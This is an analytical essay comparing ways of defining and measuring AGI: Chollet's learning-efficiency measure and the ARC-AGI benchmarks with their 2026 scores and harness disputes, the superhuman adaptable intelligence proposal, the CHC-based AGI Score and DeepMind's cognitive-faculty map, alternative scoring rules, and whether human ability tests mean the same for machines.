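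Like Legg and Hutter's measure, these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and says other definitions may be equally valid. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he restricts the range of tasks to those that matter to people, because he thinks that is the only range anyone can meaningfully test.

### Why this definition fits neither side

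The learning-efficiency definition resembles a task-performance definition because testers apply it by giving a system tasks and scoring its behaviour. But it also focuses on one function of the human mind, roughly what psychologists call fluid intelligence. This is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, as opposed to crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Maps of human mental abilities include fluid reasoning as one of several abilities.

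The definition also relies on psychology. To compare a person's learning with a machine's, a tester needs them to begin with similar knowledge, so Chollet had to specify what people know before they learn anything. He took his list from Core Knowledge, a theory based on research into infants and young children. According to this theory, people are born with a basic sense of small numbers and geometry, and expecting objects to hold together and persist and some objects to pursue goals. A fair test would assume only this knowledge and would avoid words, arrows and anything else people have to learn. Chollet adds that testers should revise the test if psychologists revise the list.

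*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to it. An experienced surgeon may learn a new technique more slowly than a student, and so do worse on Chollet's measure, but most patients would still choose the surgeon. Chollet's definition is most useful for predicting how a system will cope with situations it wasn't prepared for.

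### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. AI systems scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025, and that year's competition winner scored 24% on it. By November 2026, the best models had reached 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

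Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, believes that part of this progress came from developers training models on similar puzzles, deliberately or not. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model can generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the foundation quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's numbering of colours although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. This suggests that the puzzles were well represented in the training data, but it does not show how much that raised the score. The foundation also believes that models that reason at length before answering have made a real gain in fluid intelligence.

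ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Apart from instructions on how to reply, the prompt says only that this is a game and that the goal is to win. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

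The score for a level compares the number of actions a person needed with the number the system needed:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to system actions penalises systems that try everything until something works. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline. Only actions in the game count, so a system can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

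The foundation's competition report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. The two are equivalent only if the person and the machine start with similar knowledge. In the terms of Chollet's formula, the score measures something like experience (E) but not prior knowledge (P). The designers try to keep P equal by making each game unlike existing video games and keeping most of the games private.

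The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but as many as eight out of ten testers may have failed a particular game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so it excludes those who got stuck. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A system that scores 100% is therefore well ahead of the average tester.

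### Results from March to November 2026

| Month in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
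| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize publishes results from both harnesses, so the October and November scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they came from the Standard harness.

Success on the grid puzzles did not guarantee success on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November, but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Training on similar puzzles may have inflated the grid scores, or the gap may arise because the games require exploration and finding a goal, which the puzzles do not.

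Developers could also have produced some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores by training models on similar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It also describes tests on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built on common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

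The correct statement of the rules before the first move shows how a count of actions can mislead. A player who already knows the rules needs very few actions but learns almost nothing from the game, and Chollet's formula counts that prior knowledge as a high P. Ning thinks the results are consistent with training on this genre of game, though Witness cannot be used to determine what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead credits stronger reasoning, and Opus 5 did solve five games that no earlier model had solved. Witness is one researcher's benchmark, and these results are not direct evidence about Astra.

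### Is the harness's memory part of Astra's ability?

Astra's two scores come from two harnesses that handle its reasoning between moves differently. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

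Astra's best score on each harness came from a different effort setting, but that explains very little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness. Effort made a large difference on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting, but almost none on the Provider Adapter harness, where it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the 96.7% score. It also criticises reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

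Before Astra came out, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official test harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a similar effect.

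Chollet's definition suggests deciding which harnesses to allow by looking at where their information comes from. If a harness contains knowledge of the games, its designers have supplied part of the solution, which increases P. Researchers at Duke University built a harness of this kind with a few public games in mind. In one variant of a game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and zero without it, but in another game the model scored zero either way. ARC Prize built a harness with as much human strategy as possible, which its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 95.3% on the public games. A harness that only gave a model memory and tools for running code scored 5.2% in May.

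The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra no information about the games. It preserves what Astra has worked out from one move to the next, just as human testers remember their own thoughts. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would play badly too, but that would not show that they learn slowly. The higher score is therefore the better estimate of how efficiently Astra learns within a game. This memory only has to last for one game, so the result does not settle whether external storage can count as memory in general.

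There is still a good case for reporting the lower score. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which requires a model to judge what is worth writing down. The Standard harness also tests every company's model under the same conditions. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that this may make companies harder to compare.

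Claims about other harnesses need more caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 reached that score with the Strands SDK, compared with its official score of 30.16%, but Strands was testing its own product.

By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did. Running at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. Astra cost more per game than the human testers, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's paper mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as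 alternatives to efficiency in information, but leaves them out of the main formula.

### Does a perfect score mean AGI?

After Astra's results, ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It said it had made clear when ARC-AGI-3 launched that saturating the benchmark, meaning reaching the top of its scale, would not prove AGI.

ARC Prize has kept the same definition of AGI while changing its test: an AGI can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between current AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the benchmark. The benchmark's games cover a small part of the range of human skills. Their rules are fixed, each has a definite end, and chance plays no part. Learning to run a shop or to comfort a grieving friend has none of those features. A system that fails the games doesn't meet the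 definition, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere, so ARC Prize's caution follows from its definition.

Some of ARC Prize's rule changes have also made high scores easier to achieve. At launch, the human baseline was the second-best performance among ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April, it was the median performance of those who finished. ARC Prize originally refused to use any harness for official scores, but it now also publishes results from the Provider Adapter.

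The next benchmark could still raise the threshold. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. Untrained members of the public set the standard for ARC-AGI-3, but very few of them could do AI research or found a new branch of science. If the next test includes tasks that most people cannot learn to do, failing it would not show that a system learns less well than a typical human. Under this definition, the natural point to stop raising the threshold is when nobody can devise a learning task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for the system.

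### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Some researchers agree with Chollet about learning but want to abandon the term AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make this case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They define superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

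They mainly argue that human intelligence isn't general, so a machine that matched it wouldn't be general either. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and people overlook how narrow their abilities are because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player, but ordinary computers play far better. Some animals navigate by echo, which people do poorly.

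Carlsen loses to computers, which shows that people are weak at chess, not that they lack breadth. People have breadth because the same kind of mind can learn chess, plumbing and medicine, each to a useful standard.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis holds that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's argument is also too broad, because a laptop with unlimited memory and time could compute anything computable without being intelligent.

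Chollet's 2019 paper contains a better answer. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim, climb and play basketball, even though humans did not evolve to play basketball, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies are general relative to the activities people care about and highly specialised relative to the whole universe, and he thinks human minds are the same. The word "general" usually implies a range, as in a general hospital, which treats many conditions but provides only medical care. Goldfeder and colleagues nonetheless call it a contradiction to describe something as general "in a limited sense".

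The "no free lunch" theorem is compatible with Chollet's definition of general intelligence. The theorem states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, an average that gives equal weight to problems nobody will ever meet. The theorem rules out a method that beats the others across all possible problems, but Chollet's definition requires generality only within the human range of problems.

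Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is closest to Chollet's. They differ from him mainly in setting a superhuman standard and in rejecting comparison with people as a measure of progress, because they think it would limit AI to human tasks. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. This is compatible with Chollet's definition, which would count a single learning system as general if it could train itself into either specialist.

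SAI is no easier to test than the definitions it is meant to replace. Goldfeder and colleagues object that OpenAI's definition would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but so would SAI's "any task humans can do". They also don't define "useful", and how fast a system learns depends on the unit of measurement. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn ARC-AGI-3's games, but cost far more per game.

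## AGI defined by a map of human mental abilities

Besides learning efficiently, people remember names, follow conversations, read maps and notice their own mistakes. An ability-map definition requires a system to match people on a whole list of such abilities, so the source of the list matters a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from a theory that psychologists built to describe how people differ.

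### How psychologists drew the map

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is a hierarchy of human mental abilities, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. To develop it, psychologists gave large groups of people many different tests and grouped the tests whose scores rose and fell together. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability.

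Suppose 1,000 people take a vocabulary test, a general knowledge quiz and a set of pattern puzzles. The correlation between two sets of scores is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. Here, it is 0.7 between the vocabulary test and the quiz, and 0.35 between the puzzles and each of the other two. A psychologist might group the vocabulary test and the quiz as signs of one broad ability, accumulated knowledge, and treat the puzzles as a sign of another, fluid reasoning. All three correlations are above zero, so people who do well on one test tend to do better than average on the others. This suggests a more general ability behind all three.

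However, three tests are too few to establish this. A single ability would produce the same correlations if it affected the vocabulary test and the quiz strongly and the puzzles weakly. Researchers therefore use several tests of each suspected ability. They then apply factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that would account for all the correlations.

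The resulting hierarchy has three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as linking a face to a name. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 of these in the version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The top level is g, the general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others. Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that fluid reasoning typically tracks g closely and processing speed less so.

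Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, and point out that nearly all major intelligence tests given one-to-one now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. They refer readers elsewhere for its limitations. One that matters when the theory is used as a checklist is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If every adult recognised a cup equally well, cup recognition would produce no differences in scores and so would not appear on the map, even though a machine might lack that ability.

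The theory's age makes its list of mental abilities hard to rig. Aguilera Briones gives the definition a high mark for breadth because the theory fixes the list in advance, so nobody can narrow it after seeing what a system is good at. Decisions about how to adapt the tests for machines and weight the results lack this protection, because people made them recently and with AI in mind.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

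Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility means breadth of ability, and proficiency means skill in each area. The standard is one person rather than the combined expertise of all educated people, so an AGI would not have to be able to both perform surgery and argue tax cases.

A score of 100% represents a person who has mastered everything in the tests, which would be unusual even among people with degrees. The sample items include solving a calculus integral and judging which of two musical notes is higher, and many graduates would fail at least one of these.

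Hendrycks and colleagues adapted McGrew's list to suit software, dropping abilities such as smell, touch and bodily coordination. They also split one broad ability, the storage and retrieval of long-term memories, into two. If they had kept it as one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%, because its worst ability would have counted for less.

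Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total AGI Score, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI. For each ability, the table gives a paraphrased sample item and the points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Ability | Sample item | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
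| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
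| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total (AGI Score)** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 on this measure of progress towards AGI. Seven of those points came from reasoning and six from mathematics. Ten, a third of the gain, came from seeing and hearing, because GPT-4 could not perceive images or sound at all, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

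Each ability's score is also the sum of smaller scores, which can be just as uneven. For memory retrieval, GPT-5 scored 4%, with 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). Speed is measured by ten tests worth one point each. Both models passed reading, writing and simple arithmetic and failed the other seven, which include reacting quickly to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for induction (working out a rule from examples), and no marks for adaptation.

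These scores look more precise than they are, because they depend on the tester's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and invite anyone to test a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, rather than providing a fixed set of questions with an answer key. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, and it lets testers replace faulty benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful graders could therefore give the same system different scores. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also does not state whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when somebody prompts it.

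### Zero for memory, and workarounds for it

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The items test whether a system retains something new, such as a user's preferences, the plot of a film it watched last weekend or a new format for a balance sheet. GPT-5 had extensive knowledge from its training but could not add to it afterwards.

Developers can partly hide this gap by putting everything relevant into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. They argue that long contexts are expensive and inefficient, and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Searching a database can also hide a model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training, or its lack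 of a lasting store of its own experiences.

This is stricter than their definition requires, since a system that passes the memory tests by searching its notes has still passed. Their practical complaints are reasonable, but better tests could address them. A tester could teach a system a hundred small facts over three weeks and then ask about all of them, and the system would score lower if the workaround failed.

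In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) go through GPT-5's gaps and judge that ordinary engineering can probably close all of them except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. Khoja is also a co-author of the definition. Their figures show rapid improvement in vision. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than guessing.

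### No published score for later models

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models would probably score differently. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no one seems to have published a score for any later model. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast of when a system will reach 95%, but he did not score them.

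Some of GPT-5's zeros are almost certainly out of date for newer models. The sample test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right or wrong. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to discover unstated rules, and GPT-6 Astra did very well on it. Astra therefore probably wouldn't score zero for adaptation, though it would have to take the card-sorting test to confirm this. Its ARC-AGI-3 result doesn't show whether it would remember the game a week later.

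### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up a different map in March 2026. They argue that earlier proposals, including Hendrycks's, leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The second criticism is justified, because the AGI Score uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark but comes without scores from a sample of such adults.

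Their map has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting an impulse and switching between ways of thinking

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

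The two maps group mental abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and mathematics their own entries, while Burnell and colleagues put reading under perception and scientific and mathematical knowledge under memory. Burnell and colleagues count attention and metacognition as faculties, but neither has a separate entry in the AGI Score. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

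How a framework groups mental abilities can change which weaknesses stand out. Burnell and colleagues count both knowledge of the world and memory of particular events as memory. A system that knew nearly everything in an encyclopaedia but forgot each conversation might get a middling memory score if a tester averaged the results, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a conspicuous zero.

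Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system in three stages. In the first, testers give it a broad set of tasks that target particular abilities. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and ideally be kept private. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results.

The testers then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a lower standard than Hendrycks's, which uses a well-educated adult.

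The final step is to build a cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for attention. Researchers call a profile like this jagged, meaning that it is far above the human level on some abilities and far below it on others. GPT-5 also has a jagged profile.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the median person on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want to examine such a result further before drawing conclusions from it.

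Being above the median on all ten faculties is a hard standard to meet. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in 11 would qualify. A system could therefore miss this standard and still be as capable across the ten faculties as a typical adult, who is also below the median on at least one.

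The main paper illustrates these patterns with three hypothetical systems, so it has no equivalent of GPT-5's row. Burnell and colleagues say that much of the map still lacks good tests, especially metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also warn that scores will be uncertain, because a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure and because the same AI system can give different answers to the same question.

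Burnell and colleagues would measure what a system accomplishes and not how it does so, as their treatment of memory shows. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because the human brain has different mechanisms for them, but Burnell and colleagues think those mechanisms may be irrelevant to machines. They would test only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, so they would give it credit for a built-in diary, which Hendrycks and colleagues might call a contortion.

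Measuring only what a system accomplishes also creates problems. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution and would decide test by test which tools to allow.

### How the total depends on the scoring rule

Hendrycks and colleagues combine the ten scores into one by adding up the points, which is the same as averaging the ten abilities. GPT-5's scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their average is 57%.

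An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and say that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit such a system. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison suggests scoring a system by its lowest ability, which would give GPT-5 a score of 0.

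Fourati (2025) proposes a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. It uses the generalised mean, a formula that includes the average, the lowest score and everything in between:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Each s is the score on one ability. The formula raises every score to the power p, averages the results and then raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For two abilities with scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50, the harmonic mean is 40 and the lowest score is 25.

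GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because its lowest score is 0. Fourati thinks this is too harsh and the plain average too generous, so he averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The result is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, but the one-point difference hardly matters.

Fourati's combined score of 24% for GPT-5 depends heavily on how he handles zeros. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to 0, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number, about one-millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% of full marks instead, the geometric mean would have been 39% and the combined score about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten for each ability, so their tests can't distinguish a millionth of full marks from a hundredth and provide no basis for choosing between them.

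The table applies each rule to GPT-5 and to two imaginary systems. Reynolds's unequal weights, explained below, are included for comparison.

| Scoring rule | GPT-5 | Full marks on nine abilities, zero on memory storage | 40% on all ten abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (AGI Score) | 57% | 90% | 40% |
| Average with Reynolds's weights | 64% | 93% | 40% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 24% | 38% | 40% |
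| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Fourati's measure ranks a system that is mediocre at everything slightly above one that matches an educated adult at everything except storing new memories. Yet few people would choose the mediocre system for a job that takes a day or less. Severe amnesia also shows that rules based on the weakest ability can be too strict. People with it may need a lot of help and be unable to form lasting memories, but they can still talk, reason and solve puzzles, and nobody would put their general intelligence at zero.

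Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the second version of ARC-AGI, which were about 10% and 18% depending on the model variant. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. This is weak evidence because a model's benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the benchmark, so a match between two unrelated scales could easily be a coincidence.

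An average is better than the lowest score for tracking progress, because it rises when any ability improves. The lowest score was 0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it would have shown no progress between them, but it is better for finding what holds a system back. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. The average would rise by three points, to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%.

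The choice of rule doesn't affect whether a system counts as an AGI, though, as long as the threshold is 100%. No ability can earn more than full marks, so a system can average 100% only by getting full marks on all ten abilities, and it would then score 100% under every other rule too. The choice can matter only if the threshold is lower. Even at the 95% threshold that Khoja uses in his forecast, a system could lose at most half the marks for any one ability, so the system with amnesia would still fail. People may misread 57% as "more than halfway to AGI", but the scoring doesn't imply that the second half will take as long as the first or that half the abilities are worth half as much as all ten.

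### Should every ability count equally?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say that other weightings could be reasonable. Reynolds objects that equal weighting is a strong claim. He argues that a zero for memory should matter more than a zero for speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

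He suggests weighting each ability mainly by how closely it tracks g in people and partly by whether other abilities depend on it. In his illustrative version, reasoning counts for 14%, general knowledge and mathematics for 13% each, working memory and literacy for 12% each, seeing and hearing for 8% each, memory storage and retrieval for 7% each, and speed for 6%.

These weights do not fix the problem he started with. Memory storage now counts for 7% of the total instead of 10%, so GPT-5's score rises to 64% and the system with amnesia scores 93% rather than 90%. Storage and retrieval together count for 14%, as much as reasoning, but each has a low weight because they are scored separately. GPT-5 gains from the new weights because the abilities closest to g in people happen to include several that language models are good at.

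Reynolds uses a separate set of tests to detect forgetting. He notes that a system might score 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, and that a single round of testing would miss the drop. He would therefore retest systems after delays and without their usual tools, and report whether they kept what they had learned, whether they corrected their mistakes and whether their profile kept its shape. He checks the profile's shape by correlating the old scores with the new ones. This would miss a uniform decline, because a system whose ten scores all fell by half would have a perfect correlation. Measuring what a system has retained is more useful, and bears directly on the gap that changing the weights cannot close.

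With equal weights, some weaknesses also count more than once. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, six were for visual processing, four for auditory processing, and six for working memory tasks that involve images, sound or a combination of senses. Some of the points lost under reasoning may have the same cause. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text, which suggests that they could often reason about the patterns but had trouble seeing them. A developer who fixed vision might therefore raise a model's scores for three or four abilities at once, which is a reason not to treat the ten scores as ten independent obstacles.

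### Leaving out the body

Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch out of their AGI Score because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. A system can therefore score 100% without being able to tie a shoelace. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, which also draws on CHC theory, gives half the weight of its generality score to a single category of sensory and motor ability. The other half is the average of four kinds of reasoning: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal. A system with perfect scores in all four but no sensory or motor ability would score 50%.

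Burnell and colleagues take a middle position on physical abilities. They list controlling a body or a robot as one of the abilities under generation. They say touch and smell could be useful for a system that cooks or works in a factory, but don't cover these senses in detail because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

People who are paralysed lose most of their bodily skills without becoming less intelligent, which supports leaving those skills out of the AGI Score. But the same is true of people who are blind or deaf, and the score gives 20% to seeing and hearing. It also mixes mental abilities with features of equipment, such as how natural a system's voice sounds and how fast it can move a mouse pointer. These choices make more sense as a description of what software needs than as a theory of intelligence. An AI office assistant has to read charts and follow meetings,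 but does not need hands. The score would be nearly useless for a household robot because it leaves out touch and coordination.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading and recommend publishing the ten-number profile with it. An employer who wants help with contracts can then look at reading and reasoning, while one who wants an assistant for a year-long project can look at memory first. The profile is still sometimes too coarse. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 4% for memory retrieval, but this number doesn't show that both got zero for avoiding hallucinations, which anyone planning to rely on their facts needs to know.

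## Whether tests of human abilities mean the same for machines

An employer who picks an AI assistant by its profile of test scores assumes that a high score for memory or reading means the same for a machine as for a job applicant. Psychologists have spent decades working out what such scores mean for people. A simple memory test shows why their findings may not apply to machines.

### What a digit-span score predicts

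In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults can repeat about seven. Few people need this skill now that phones store numbers, but the test samples working memory, and people with good working memory also tend to be good at following complicated instructions, doing sums in their heads and solving unfamiliar problems. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) cites a 1990 paper by Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal called "Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!"

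A language model whose context window holds a million tokens (words or parts of words) can refer to thousands of digits while it answers, like a person reading them off a sheet of paper. Its score for recalling digits is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons. The results of Hendrycks and colleagues fit this. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory in text, which includes recalling short lists of digits, but GPT-4 got no points for reasoning and GPT-5 got seven out of ten. A harder memory test might have separated the two models.

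Human tests can also make a machine look worse than it is. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for recognising letters, which includes filling the gap in "do_r". That result would be baffling in a person, but GPT-4 receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, so spelling can be harder for it than composing a paragraph.

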